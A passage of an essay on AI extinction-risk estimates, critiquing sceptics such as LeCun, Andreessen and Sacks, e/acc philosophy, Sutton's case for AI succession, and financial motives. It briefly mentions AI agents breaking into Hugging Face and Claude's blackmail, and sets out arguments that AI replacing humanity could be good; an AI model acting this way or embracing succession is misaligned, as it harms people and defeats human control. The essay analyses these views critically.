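In the remarks Axios reported, LeCun called any estimate a wild guess but still ranked AI doom far below nuclear holocaust. People can sometimes rank two things they can't measure, but only if they know something about both, as when someone without scales knows that a horse is heavier than a dog. If the probability of AI catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.001 to 20 percent, it could easily be higher than the probability of nuclear holocaust. To rank it far lower, LeCun has to rule out the top of that range, which requires the kind of knowledge he says nobody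 has.

Pinker dismisses Alexander's numbers as expressions of mood, but he still calls most doom scenarios "preposterous." That amounts to a very low estimate, and it needs as much support as a low number would. If 20 percent is unfounded because nobody has a method for calculating it, 0.01 percent is unfounded for the same reason.

An alien landing in the next ten years is unlikely by ordinary induction, because aliens haven't landed in any year of recorded history. Our low estimate for aliens is therefore based on evidence, and it doesn't show, as a sceptic might argue, that claims without evidence should get a low probability by default. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can use that kind of induction for AI, so their comparison with aliens makes AI extinction sound unlikely without giving a reason to think it is.

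They are fairly consistent, in that they don't want anyone to take the superforecasters' 0.38 percent too seriously either, though they would trust it over the experts' 3 percent. But they examine only reasons forecasters might guess too high, such as the tendency of people who already fear AI to take up forecasting. They explain in a footnote that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric", because people use high estimates to justify restricting freedom. This is a defensible political view, but it isn't evidence that the true risk is at the low end. A critic could also put the burden on AI companies, since a drug company has to show that its medicine is safe before selling it, and AI companies may be exposing far more people to a risk those people never accepted.

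A person can refuse to give a number without dismissing the danger. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he was less worried than the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, but didn't know how worried he ought to be, and that the stakes were high enough that he wanted many people to think about it. He adds that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1 percent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This calculation doesn't need a figure for the total risk, though the total would have to be at least 0.1 percent for a reduction that large to be possible.

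### Do choices reveal a number anyway?

A common reply to people who refuse is that they have to act, and that their actions imply a probability. Suppose a policy costs C and removes a share r of the risk of extinction, and extinction would be a loss of L. By expected value, the policy is worthwhile if the probability p is above

p* = C / (r × L)

At the value American regulators place on a life, L is $80 quadrillion. A research programme that cost $8 billion and removed a tenth of the risk would have a p* of one in a million. A long slowdown of AI that removed the same share but cost $80 trillion, most of a year's world output, would have a p* of 1 percent.

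| View of the risk | $8 billion programme | $80 trillion slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten million | No | No |
| 0.01% | Yes | No |
| 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Anywhere from 0.001% to 20% | Yes, at every value | Depends on the value |

On this argument, a government that rejects the cheap programme is acting as if the risk were below one in a million, whether or not its ministers give a number.

But we can't infer that much from the choice, because the ministers may simply doubt that the programme would work. If they think it would remove only one part in 100,000 of the risk, p* rises to 1 percent, and turning it down is consistent with any estimate below that. Even when we can infer something about p from a choice, we learn only whether p is above or below the threshold.

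People's choices also don't always fit a single probability. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they expect more than 30. Defenders of single probabilities call this a mistake. Others think it is reasonable to prefer bets whose odds you know.

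People who have only a range of probabilities can still use a decision rule. One rule is to judge each policy by whichever probability in the range makes it look worst. At 20 percent, both policies reduce the expected loss, so this rule supports even the slowdown. Its weakness is that the decision depends on the highest probability that can't be ruled out. Another rule is to keep to the default unless a change would be better at every value in the range. This supports the cheap programme but not the slowdown, which would waste money at 0.001 percent.

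The second rule depends on what people treat as the default. If the default is that companies keep building more powerful AI, the rule protects them from a slowdown. If the default is a world without superintelligence, the rule would probably forbid building it, since a 20 percent risk of catastrophe would outweigh the benefits for most people. Someone who refuses to give a number can therefore still make decisions, but has to defend a rule and a default instead.

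### What governments should do

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy close to the rule that favours the default, which for them is freedom to develop AI. They argue that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence.

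Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked why the policies shouldn't have to do more good than harm if the risk is high, as well as if it is low. Protecting power stations from hackers passes both tests because it is useful whether or not AI becomes dangerous. But policies that would be fine at 0.001 percent could be badly inadequate at 20 percent, and someone who can't choose between those figures should worry about underestimating the risk as well as overestimating it.

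Englander also objected to their claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. The claim may be true, and people can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. But they say nobody can estimate this risk, so the claim needs its own argument, which they promised for a later essay.

Someone who is confident that the risk is one in ten million has no reason to spend even $8 billion on it, and little reason to look for more evidence, because they don't expect to find anything that would change their mind. Someone with a wide range has a strong reason to look, since better evidence could settle whether a slowdown is worthwhile. They should want incident reports, independent tests and access for outside researchers, all of which matter less to someone who is already confident that the risk is tiny.

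A low estimate doesn't always mean that prevention is unnecessary, because the estimate may depend on people preventing the disaster. Another commenter on the essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth that people would certainly deflect. The probability of an impact would be about zero, but only if they did deflect it. The near-zero estimate from the developer known as 15 also depends on people intervening.

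## Why do investors and accelerationists dismiss the risk?

Marc Andreessen thinks there is no risk of AI catastrophe to estimate, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody knows enough to estimate it. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and his essays are among the best-known arguments for developing AI faster. His firm's investments in AI give him a motive to dismiss the risk, but they don't show whether his arguments are good.

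### Mathematics that people own

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published in June 2023, Andreessen describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He argues that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, but AI did not evolve. He says AI isn't alive, and will no more come to life than a toaster will, so it has no goals or wants. He therefore calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error".

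The part about evolution is the same as LeCun's argument. But LeCun accepts that somebody could design an AI to want power, while Andreessen seems to deny that a machine can want anything. If Andreessen were right, and if wanting were necessary for a catastrophe, a probability of exactly zero would make sense.

But a machine can pursue a goal without wanting anything, as a chess program does when it defends its king. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder on the blog of Point Nine, another venture capital firm, objects that Andreessen's line about AI not being alive is all he says about the issue itself. That is slightly unfair, because he also appeals to ownership and demands testable claims.

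Owning a machine doesn't guarantee control over it, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Andreessen also writes in the essay that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", which would make losing control of it much more serious.

He asks what would show that the fear of AI is wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was getting close. These are fair questions, but he doesn't answer them for his own view. If nothing a machine does could count as evidence that it has goals, his claim that it has none is untestable too.

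Andreessen also compares the people who fear AI to a millenarian cult, which expects the world to end and a purified one to follow. If the comparison is accurate, it may be a reason to ignore these people, as the record of failed prophecies may be, but neither shows that the danger is small. Andreessen partly accepts this, writing that a moral panic may inflate "a legitimate concern" and that people should judge the arguments on their merits.

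His argument against a ban is better. Anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and published code, he writes, so stopping it would take a world government that monitors every computer. He would rather prosecute crimes committed with AI under existing laws and use AI to defend against attacks. But a ban could be oppressive and unworkable even if the risk were 20 percent, so this argument doesn't support his estimate of zero. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his claim that people control AI, because if nobody can stop others from building it, control depends on every owner being careful.

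Not all investors agree with Andreessen. *Why AI may not save the world*, written by a private-equity investor who is "MASSIVELY bullish" about AI, takes safety seriously and calls Andreessen's understanding of the technology superficial.

### The cost of going slowly

Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk" among the names for what he described as a decades-long campaign against technology.

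Andreessen is arguing from opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they choose something else. His favourite precedent is nuclear power, which he says the world shelved for 50 years because people associated it with nuclear weapons. He called this a horrific moral mistake on Aarthi and Sriram's podcast episode *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*. He has a point, because smoke from coal has killed far more people than nuclear reactors have. But we can make that comparison only because we know roughly how many people a reactor accident can kill, and that number is far smaller than the world's population.

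For AI, the comparison needs two numbers. Let B be the number of lives saved by getting more advanced AI a year sooner, and let Δp be the extra probability of human extinction from going that much faster. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the faster path saves lives on average if

B > Δp × 8 billion

If going faster adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk, AI has to save more than 800,000 lives in that year to make up for it. This is quite plausible. About 1.2 million people die on the roads every year, and if driverless cars cut those deaths by 82 percent, the reduction Waymo reports for injury crashes, they would save nearly a million lives a year.

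If going faster adds 5 percentage points to the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, AI would have to save 400 million lives to offset the expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so preventing every death for a year would justify at most about 0.8 percentage points of extra risk (62 million divided by 8 billion).

The added risk is usually smaller than the total risk, because a year's delay doesn't remove all of the risk. The table shows how many lives faster AI would have to save in a year, depending on the total risk and how much of it the delay would remove.

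| Total risk of extinction from AI | If a year's delay removes a tenth of it | If a year's delay removes half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 400,000 |
| 1% | 8 million | 40 million |
| 5% | 40 million | 200 million |

In the top row, accelerating is an easy choice for anyone who expects AI to produce a few good medicines. In the bottom row, AI would have to prevent about two-thirds of all deaths to justify accelerating, even if waiting barely reduced the risk.

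An accelerationist might answer that AI could do far more than cure a few diseases. Suppose it ended ageing and gave everyone another thousand years. The 62 million people who died during a year's delay would then lose 62 billion years of life. Extinction would take a thousand years from each of 8 billion people, or 8 trillion years in total, so the loss from delay is still 0.8 percent of the loss from extinction. Someone who puts the total risk below 0.8 percent should therefore never wait a year, even if waiting would remove all of it. If they put the risk at 5 percent, they should wait if a year would remove at least about a sixth of it.

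So if delay barely reduces the risk, moving fast can be justified even when the risk is fairly high. But Andreessen wrote that *any* deceleration leads to deaths, which would include a delay that gives engineers time to fix a dangerous fault. That is true only if the risk is tiny or if no delay can reduce it, and he gives no figures for either. The number of lives AI could save is also not evidence that the risk is low, just as the number of patients who need a medicine is not evidence that it has few side effects.

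Soon after the manifesto appeared, Fortune (2023) objected that AI could "just as theoretically" end lives as save them, and asked whether anyone was seriously calling for less AI in science and medicine. A government could delay the training of the most powerful general models while hospitals and drug companies kept using the models they had, which would reduce the harm from the delay. The delay would still do some harm, because the next general model might also be the best at biology.

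The argument can also be made in terms of money. In a May 2026 headline, Fortune quoted the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Suppose he meant that a $30 trillion economy would miss one year of 2 percent growth, or $600 billion. If the economy stayed that much smaller for 50 years, the loss would be $30 trillion, or 3 million lives at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. Avoiding that loss would justify adding about 0.04 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which is four times the total risk in the lists for LeCun but less than a hundredth of 5 percent.

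### Serving the universe

The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that begins with @BasedBeffJezos. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that *Forbes* identified the person behind that account as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Verdon helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose members want technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. It has attracted technology figures including Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator.

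*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) bases the movement on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to absorb energy from its surroundings and release it as heat. They take this to mean that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy. Life captures energy and copies itself. Intelligence helps life find more energy, and companies and markets do the same on a larger scale, so Jezos and bayeslord regard capitalism as a form of intelligence. They argue that regulation makes the system less varied and therefore less adaptable. They conclude that people should help this process along and follow the "will of the universe".

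They cite a theorem in support of the first step. If a process produces an amount of entropy ΔS, the theorem compares its probability with that of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

where k is a constant of nature. This explains why a dropped egg breaks and a broken one never reassembles itself. But it compares a process with its own reverse. To work out whether a planet covered in data centres is more likely than one covered in forest, you would also need to know how easily each could come about. Thermodynamics doesn't settle how fast things happen either. At ordinary pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, but diamonds last for billions of years.

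Even if the physics were right, the conclusion would not follow. Everything before the "will of the universe" is a claim about what tends to happen, and the conclusion is about what people should do. A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body's nitrogen return to the soil. The doctor might be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that would not justify refusing treatment. To get from physics to a policy, accelerationists need a separate premise that more intelligence and more energy use are good, whoever or whatever benefits.

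Beff Jezos and bayeslord do seem to accept such a premise. They declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't mind whether intelligence is biological or runs on silicon, and Verdon's part of the movement calls itself post-humanist. They compare the wish to keep humans at the centre with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. A commenter on *What's the deal with effective accelerationism (e/acc)* suspects that a committed follower would call humanity misaligned, because people came to want love, friendship and survival instead of the universe's real aim, entropy.

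Andreessen, by contrast, expects people to own and control AI indefinitely, and he insists in the manifesto that we are the masters of technology. Yet the first person on its list of patron saints expects intelligence to leave human bodies behind. Both want AI to advance faster, but their reasons are hard to reconcile.

### When replacement isn't doom

Richard Sutton gives the clearest defence of succession, the idea that AI will take over from humanity and that this can be a good thing. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he said people should prepare for it rather than resist it. He gave a four-step argument for its inevitability in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

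1. No single authority or shared view governs humanity.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He included AI-enhanced people among the possible successors, so he wasn't necessarily predicting extinction. He thought people could choose to see the new beings as their offspring and be proud of them.

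The fourth step is close to what Bostrom and Russell fear, and it conflicts with Pinker's and LeCun's view that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. Sutton largely accepts the worried people's prediction but disagrees that it would be bad. This could explain the unsourced 0 percent beside his name in the circulated table. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI permanently takes over from humans, and expects to welcome it in every case. Their p(doom) is 0 if "doom" means a bad outcome, but at least 60 percent if it means a permanent loss of human control. Some of the researchers who put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes at zero in 2022 may have held a similar view, though the survey can't show how many.

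The comparison with offspring leaves out the fact that children usually share much of their parents' outlook and don't normally push their parents aside to inherit the world. Most people also haven't agreed to have AI successors. If those successors had no experiences, the universe could end up full of activity that mattered to nobody. Beff Jezos and bayeslord reply that such "zombie" intelligence would lose out to conscious intelligence in evolution. They offer no evidence for this, and an unconscious system might well capture more energy than a conscious one.

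People who care about growth on a cosmic scale should be willing to accept long delays that make catastrophe less likely. In a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years to someone who wants as many good lives as possible. The stars will burn for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny part of their energy, while a catastrophe could waste all of it. An accelerationist can avoid this conclusion by counting an AI civilisation as a success even if no humans survive, but only if they are confident that such a civilisation would be worth having.

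### What they say now

Andreessen's public position had not visibly changed by the summer of 2026. In January, a16z reissued its 2023 podcast conversations about both essays, including *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a summary that called fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced". In May, he expected AI's long-term impact to be overwhelmingly positive, according to the summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026). By June he was also advising the president as a member of a council on science and technology, as CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) notes. In *Beyond P(doom)*, he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress were institutional, such as regulation, according to a16z's summary (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026).

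One of his newer arguments is hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to a toaster. In a podcast in May 2026, he cited Anthropic's finding that some of Claude's blackmail traced back to writing about dangerous AI, and he used it to criticise the people who wrote such material. But if he accepts the finding, he also accepts that a machine can learn harmful behaviour from its training text without anyone intending it to.

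Sacks has always made a more practical case. He was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until spring 2026, then became an outside adviser. In Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he said AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that people still had to set their goals. While in office, he told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that he was "not that worried" about a catastrophe and that the comparison with nuclear weapons was "highly overstretched" because AI is primarily a consumer technology.

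By June 2026 Sacks had conceded part of that comparison. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". He still called AI "the new climate change", a supposedly imminent catastrophe with "very little evidence to support it", but added, "We're open to evidence." His position is easier to test than Andreessen's category error argument, since new facts could change Sacks's mind. The agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. In September he told CBS News that the reaction to AI was "becoming a panic".

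His main concern is China. He said in June America was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". If China would build the same systems anyway, an American slowdown might reduce the risk very little. The opportunity-cost argument would then favour speed even for someone with a high p(doom), unless both countries agreed to slow down.

In August, Sacks warned that voluntary safety standards could become a "Trojan horse" for compulsory rules that disadvantage open models, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). The article also reports investor Chamath Palihapitiya's warning that strict rules could drive capital out of the United States. Both claims are about the harm regulation would do. Responding to a similar complaint from Sacks that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", Fortune noted that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

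After Coxon's resignation, a senior Pentagon official dismissed the extinction warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

Late that September, Bill Gates said on television that AI was "certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths". *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim* (Terzo, 2026) describes a clip, reposted by Sacks, that attributed this answer to Sacks: "There are no facts or evidence to justify these types of numbers." Gates had given a possible death toll but no probability, and a billion deaths would not be extinction. Another clip Sacks shared included the question of how Gates would stop Chinese models from developing the same abilities. That is a serious question for anyone who wants national laws, but people usually ask it about abilities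 they think could be dangerous.

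## Do financial interests explain low estimates?

Huang, Andreessen and LeCun all have money in AI, and critics suspect that this is why they see so little danger in it. The critics' claim is that people who profit from AI, or have built careers on it, believe the risk is small because believing it is large would hurt their interests. AI companies face the opposite accusation, that they warn of catastrophe because doing so is profitable.

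### What the sceptics own

Huang's stake is the easiest to measure. In September, when he gave CBS his estimate of 0 percent, his Nvidia shares were worth roughly $172.2 billion. By 2 December, the share price had fallen 28 percent and his shares were worth about $123.1 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Jensen Huang holds $52.5 million less in Nvidia stock*. At the September price, an AI slowdown that cut Nvidia's value by a tenth would have cost him about $17 billion.

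Huang has far more money at stake in his Nvidia shares than in his job. He resigned as chief executive in November and later returned. *Jensen Huang forfeits US$108 million in unvested Nvidia equity* (The Straits Times, 2026) put the awards he stood to lose by leaving at 0.08 percent of his wealth. He owned less than 4 percent of the company but was its largest individual shareholder (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant*).

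Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund called Leading the Future. By the end of March 2026 the fund's main committee had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, had given $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman $12.5 million each.

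According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the companies are spending to get a single national framework that overrides state AI rules and to defeat lawmakers who want tougher rules. Andreessen and Horowitz gave more than $113 million to all causes before the midterms, though $46.8 million of that went to a cryptocurrency group, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*. These donations show how much the two men want light regulation, but not that Andreessen's stated reasons are insincere, because someone who really believed that slowing AI causes deaths would spend the money too.

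LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years and left in late 2025, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Investors, including Nvidia, valued his company, AMI Labs, at $3.5 billion in March, according to DoNews' *杨立昆*. Each percent of AMI that he owns is worth about $35 million on paper. In August he also joined 224 Ventures, a fund with more than $100 million in assets that backs young AI companies, according to Stanciuc's *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (2026).

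LeCun's financial interests are less simple than Huang's. AMI is betting against language models, so a law that stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from training bigger ones might help it. He has a clear financial interest in persuading people that language models are a dead end. He has less to gain from persuading them that AI won't kill anyone, though a general panic about AI would presumably hurt AMI too.

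### Lying, self-deception and selection

Financial interests could be linked to low estimates in several ways. People might lie about what they believe. They might reason their way to a convenient answer without noticing, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. It is also possible that money changes no one's mind, but people who fear AI refuse to build it or invest in it, so those who remain are mostly unafraid.

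| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Lying | Private estimates are higher than public ones, and public ones change when the speaker's interests change |
| Motivated reasoning | Private and public estimates match, and both fall after a person acquires a stake |
| Selection | Estimates are already low before a person acquires a stake, and people who become worried leave |

Average risk estimates can be much lower inside AI companies than outside them even if nobody is biased, because people who worry less about AI may be more likely to work there. Suppose 50 researchers put the risk at 0 and another 50 put it at 10 percent. If 40 of the unworried and 20 of the worried take jobs at AI companies, the average estimate is 3.3 percent inside the companies and 7.5 percent outside. A low average in industry would not show that salaries distort anyone's judgment.

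Lying is the least plausible of these explanations for low extinction estimates, because Huang would die too. No public evidence suggests that he, Andreessen or LeCun privately holds a higher estimate. Motivated reasoning remains possible, because people can sincerely dismiss a risk to their own lives, as many smokers have.

### Tobacco and a motorcycle accident

Research on tobacco shows how closely authors' conclusions can match their financial interests. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with only 10 of the other 75. The difference remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for the quality of the articles.

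Tobacco is an extreme case. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about 1.3 times as often as other studies. Neither result separates motivated reasoning from selection, since a company can fund researchers who already agree with it.

An experiment can separate them by assigning the stakes at random. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues did this in a 1995 study. Students read the evidence from an injured motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a driver. Each student represented one side in a negotiation and could earn a bonus by accurately guessing what a real judge would award. When students knew their side before they read the evidence, those representing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,600 higher than those representing the driver. When they learned their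 side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900.

Selection can't explain that gap, and lying would have cost the students their bonus. They seem to have read the evidence differently because they already had a side. If AI researchers are similar, it matters whether someone first thought about the risk before or after acquiring a financial stake. We can't infer from the experiment how large the effect would be for a billionaire, or for a question that no judge will settle.

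### The charge in reverse

Hong reported that Huang told CBS that people stirring up fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but that he didn't know their motives. LeCun was more specific in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, saying that the heads of AI companies have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He has also called Amodei "deluded", according to the headline of Forlini's interview. A deluded person believes what he says, so LeCun's two remarks together amount to an accusation of motivated reasoning.

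Journalists make the charge too. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic warnings a proven way to build market hype and influence regulation. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves.

The mechanism behind the claim about regulation is sound. If complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a rival with $50 million spends 20 percent. Large companies can therefore gain from rules they complain about. But New York's RAISE Act exempts small developers, so its burden falls on the large companies.

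Worried companies also spend money on politics. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety and transparency (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't let the group spend the company's donations on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million to the associated election network, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. That network and Leading the Future together spent $21.3 million for and against a single candidate in a New York primary.

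OpenAI's president, Brockman, has helped pay for a campaign against strict rules, while its chief executive, Altman, has called for caution. Brockman's donations count against the view that OpenAI warns of danger in order to win strict rules that only it can meet. The company might gain from some kinds of regulation and lose from others, but its leaders aren't acting as if they share one plan.

### Alexander's reply

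Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of the accusation, in which companies promote AI safety to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism, or to obtain rules that shut out competitors. He thinks any such plot would be incredibly dumb, and that all three versions are clearly false because experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried and the company heads were worried before they had companies.

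He bases the first reason on the 2024 round of Grace's survey, whose 1,580 respondents he describes as mostly academics without a company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted society to give safety research more priority. He also points out that Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and that Bengio, who began warning about it the same year, didn't work for a major AI company either.

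This is good evidence that people can fear AI without being paid to. But the survey results he cites don't support "just as concerned", because they have no separate figure for researchers in industry. The best-known estimates from inside the companies, such as Hubinger's, come from people who chose to speak. A proper comparison would require asking random samples of both groups the same question, and even then any difference could arise because people with different views of AI choose different jobs. Academics aren't entirely disinterested either, since many have spent their careers on AI and would lose funding and prestige if governments restricted it.

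Former employees are more persuasive witnesses, because some of them risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. But he now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, so his career depends on people taking the risk seriously. Alexander thinks Coxon gave up millions too. Tenbarge says Coxon reportedly spent only about six weeks at Anthropic, or a few months at most, so most of that money was presumably equity Coxon had yet to earn. Such departures fit a selection effect, in which worried people keep leaving and those who stay are on average less worried.

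Alexander's second reason is stronger. A transcript from October 2013 records Amodei discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried about how to make rival developers cooperate on safety. So he can't have invented the fear to sell Claude, though he could still be exaggerating it now, or emphasising it because customers and recruits like a company that sounds responsible.

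Amodei's history also shows that worry about AI doesn't always keep people out of the field. Some worried people start AI companies because they want careful people to build it first. A company that stopped building would soon lose its investors, so competition leaves the frontier to people who keep building, whether they think there is no danger or that they are the best people to handle it.

### Do the sceptics pass the same tests?

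Pinker has no known financial stake in AI, and his argument is older than the modern industry. In his 1997 book *How the Mind Works*, he asked why anyone would need to order a robot not to do harm, when it would be easier never to order it to do any. He does have a reputation to protect as the author of bestsellers about how much better life has become, but if writing books counts as a disqualifying interest, it also disqualifies Yudkowsky and Soares.

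LeCun's case is less clear. Alexander hints at a financial motive when he remarks in passing that the third "godfather" of AI runs a $3 billion company and says he isn't worried. The hint is unfair if it refers only to that company, AMI, because LeCun was saying the same things years before he founded it. But he was already at Meta when he and Zador published their argument in 2019, so the argument doesn't predate his first large stake in the industry.

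His change of employer is a better test. Meta was spending billions on language models when he worked there, and he now runs a company that is betting against them. His opinion of AI catastrophe hasn't visibly changed. This counts against the idea that he says whatever suits his current employer, though both jobs gave him a reason to want AI research to continue.

Many of the researchers who answered 0 in Grace's surveys were probably academics too. If Alexander can use unaffiliated researchers to show that fear of AI isn't a corporate plot, sceptics can make the same argument about dismissing that fear.

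### What a motive can change

LeCun's financial interests have no bearing on whether his argument about evolution and the drive for power is sound. Readers can examine its steps for themselves. The same is true of Russell's argument that a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Motives matter when someone asks to be believed without giving reasons others can check. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is below 1 percent, and a disinterested expert says only "0 percent". If such experts say this 80 percent of the time when the risk is below 1 percent and 20 percent of the time when it isn't, then by Bayes' rule you should now be 80 percent sure that it is below 1 percent.

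Now suppose there is an even chance that the expert's interests would produce a "0 percent" regardless of the actual risk. You would then hear it 90 percent of the time if the risk is low and 60 percent of the time if it isn't, so you should be only 60 percent sure that the risk is low. If the expert was certain to say zero either way, you should stay at 50 percent. You should never drop below 50 percent, because bias weakens the expert's statement as evidence of low risk without making it evidence of high risk. The same calculation applies to an unexplained "10 percent" from someone whose employer benefits from sounding powerful.

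Remarks that go against a speaker's interests deserve extra weight for the same reason. Huang had little to gain by calling concerns about AI safety legitimate, and Sacks had little to gain by comparing Anthropic's Mythos to a cyber weapon.

Motives also matter when only one side can see the evidence. A company that tests its own models decides which results to publish, so an outside review such as METR's is stronger evidence than another assurance from the company, even if everyone involved is honest.

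When people with no financial stake have answered the same question, the opinion of someone who has one matters little. For example, readers don't need to rely on Huang's view of the risk by 2030, because the superforecasters also put it close to zero. His phrase "complete nonsense" set no time limit, and the superforecasters give it less support because their estimate for 2100 was much higher.

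## What do near-zero numbers do in public debate?

Huang's 0 percent usually appears beside a figure like Hubinger's 10 percent in news stories and tables of p(doom) values, and few readers will work through the arguments behind either number. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, noted that the term "p(doom)" had suddenly become mainstream and joked that anyone who finds the subject too complicated can just make up a number.

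Quoting a near-zero estimate beside a high one correctly shows that experts disagree, but it also makes them look evenly split. In Grace's 2022 survey, researchers who answered 10 percent or more outnumbered those who answered zero by almost two to one. A two-sided story also leaves out the quarter or so who answered somewhere in between.

An estimate of zero can also reassure people, as Marcus set out to do in his September essay about 2030. That is useful if he is right and people include the date when they repeat his estimate.

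Starting from zero also affects who bears the burden of proof. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought it should fall on the worried side. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence or a technology that could kill everyone, the commenter argued, so people who expect a break with the past should explain why it is coming. It is fair to ask them to make their case first, but if their explanation fails to convince, their claim is only unproven and can still have a probability of 5 percent.

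### Three answers and three averages

Journalists and officials often want a single figure for what experts think. Suppose three experts answer 0.01, 5 and 20 percent. The arithmetic mean is 8.3 percent and the median is 5 percent. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the three people's odds together and takes the cube root:

(0.0001/0.9999 × 0.05/0.95 × 0.2/0.8)^(1/3) ≈ 0.011

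Odds of 0.011 to 1 equal a probability of about 1.1 percent. The table keeps the answers of 5 and 20 percent and changes only the lowest one.

| Lowest answer | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 8.3% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 0.0001% | 8.3% | 5% | 0.24% |
| 0 | 8.3% | 5% | 0 |

The sceptic hardly affects the arithmetic mean but can push the geometric mean as low as they like. Someone certain of doom can push the geometric mean up in the same way.

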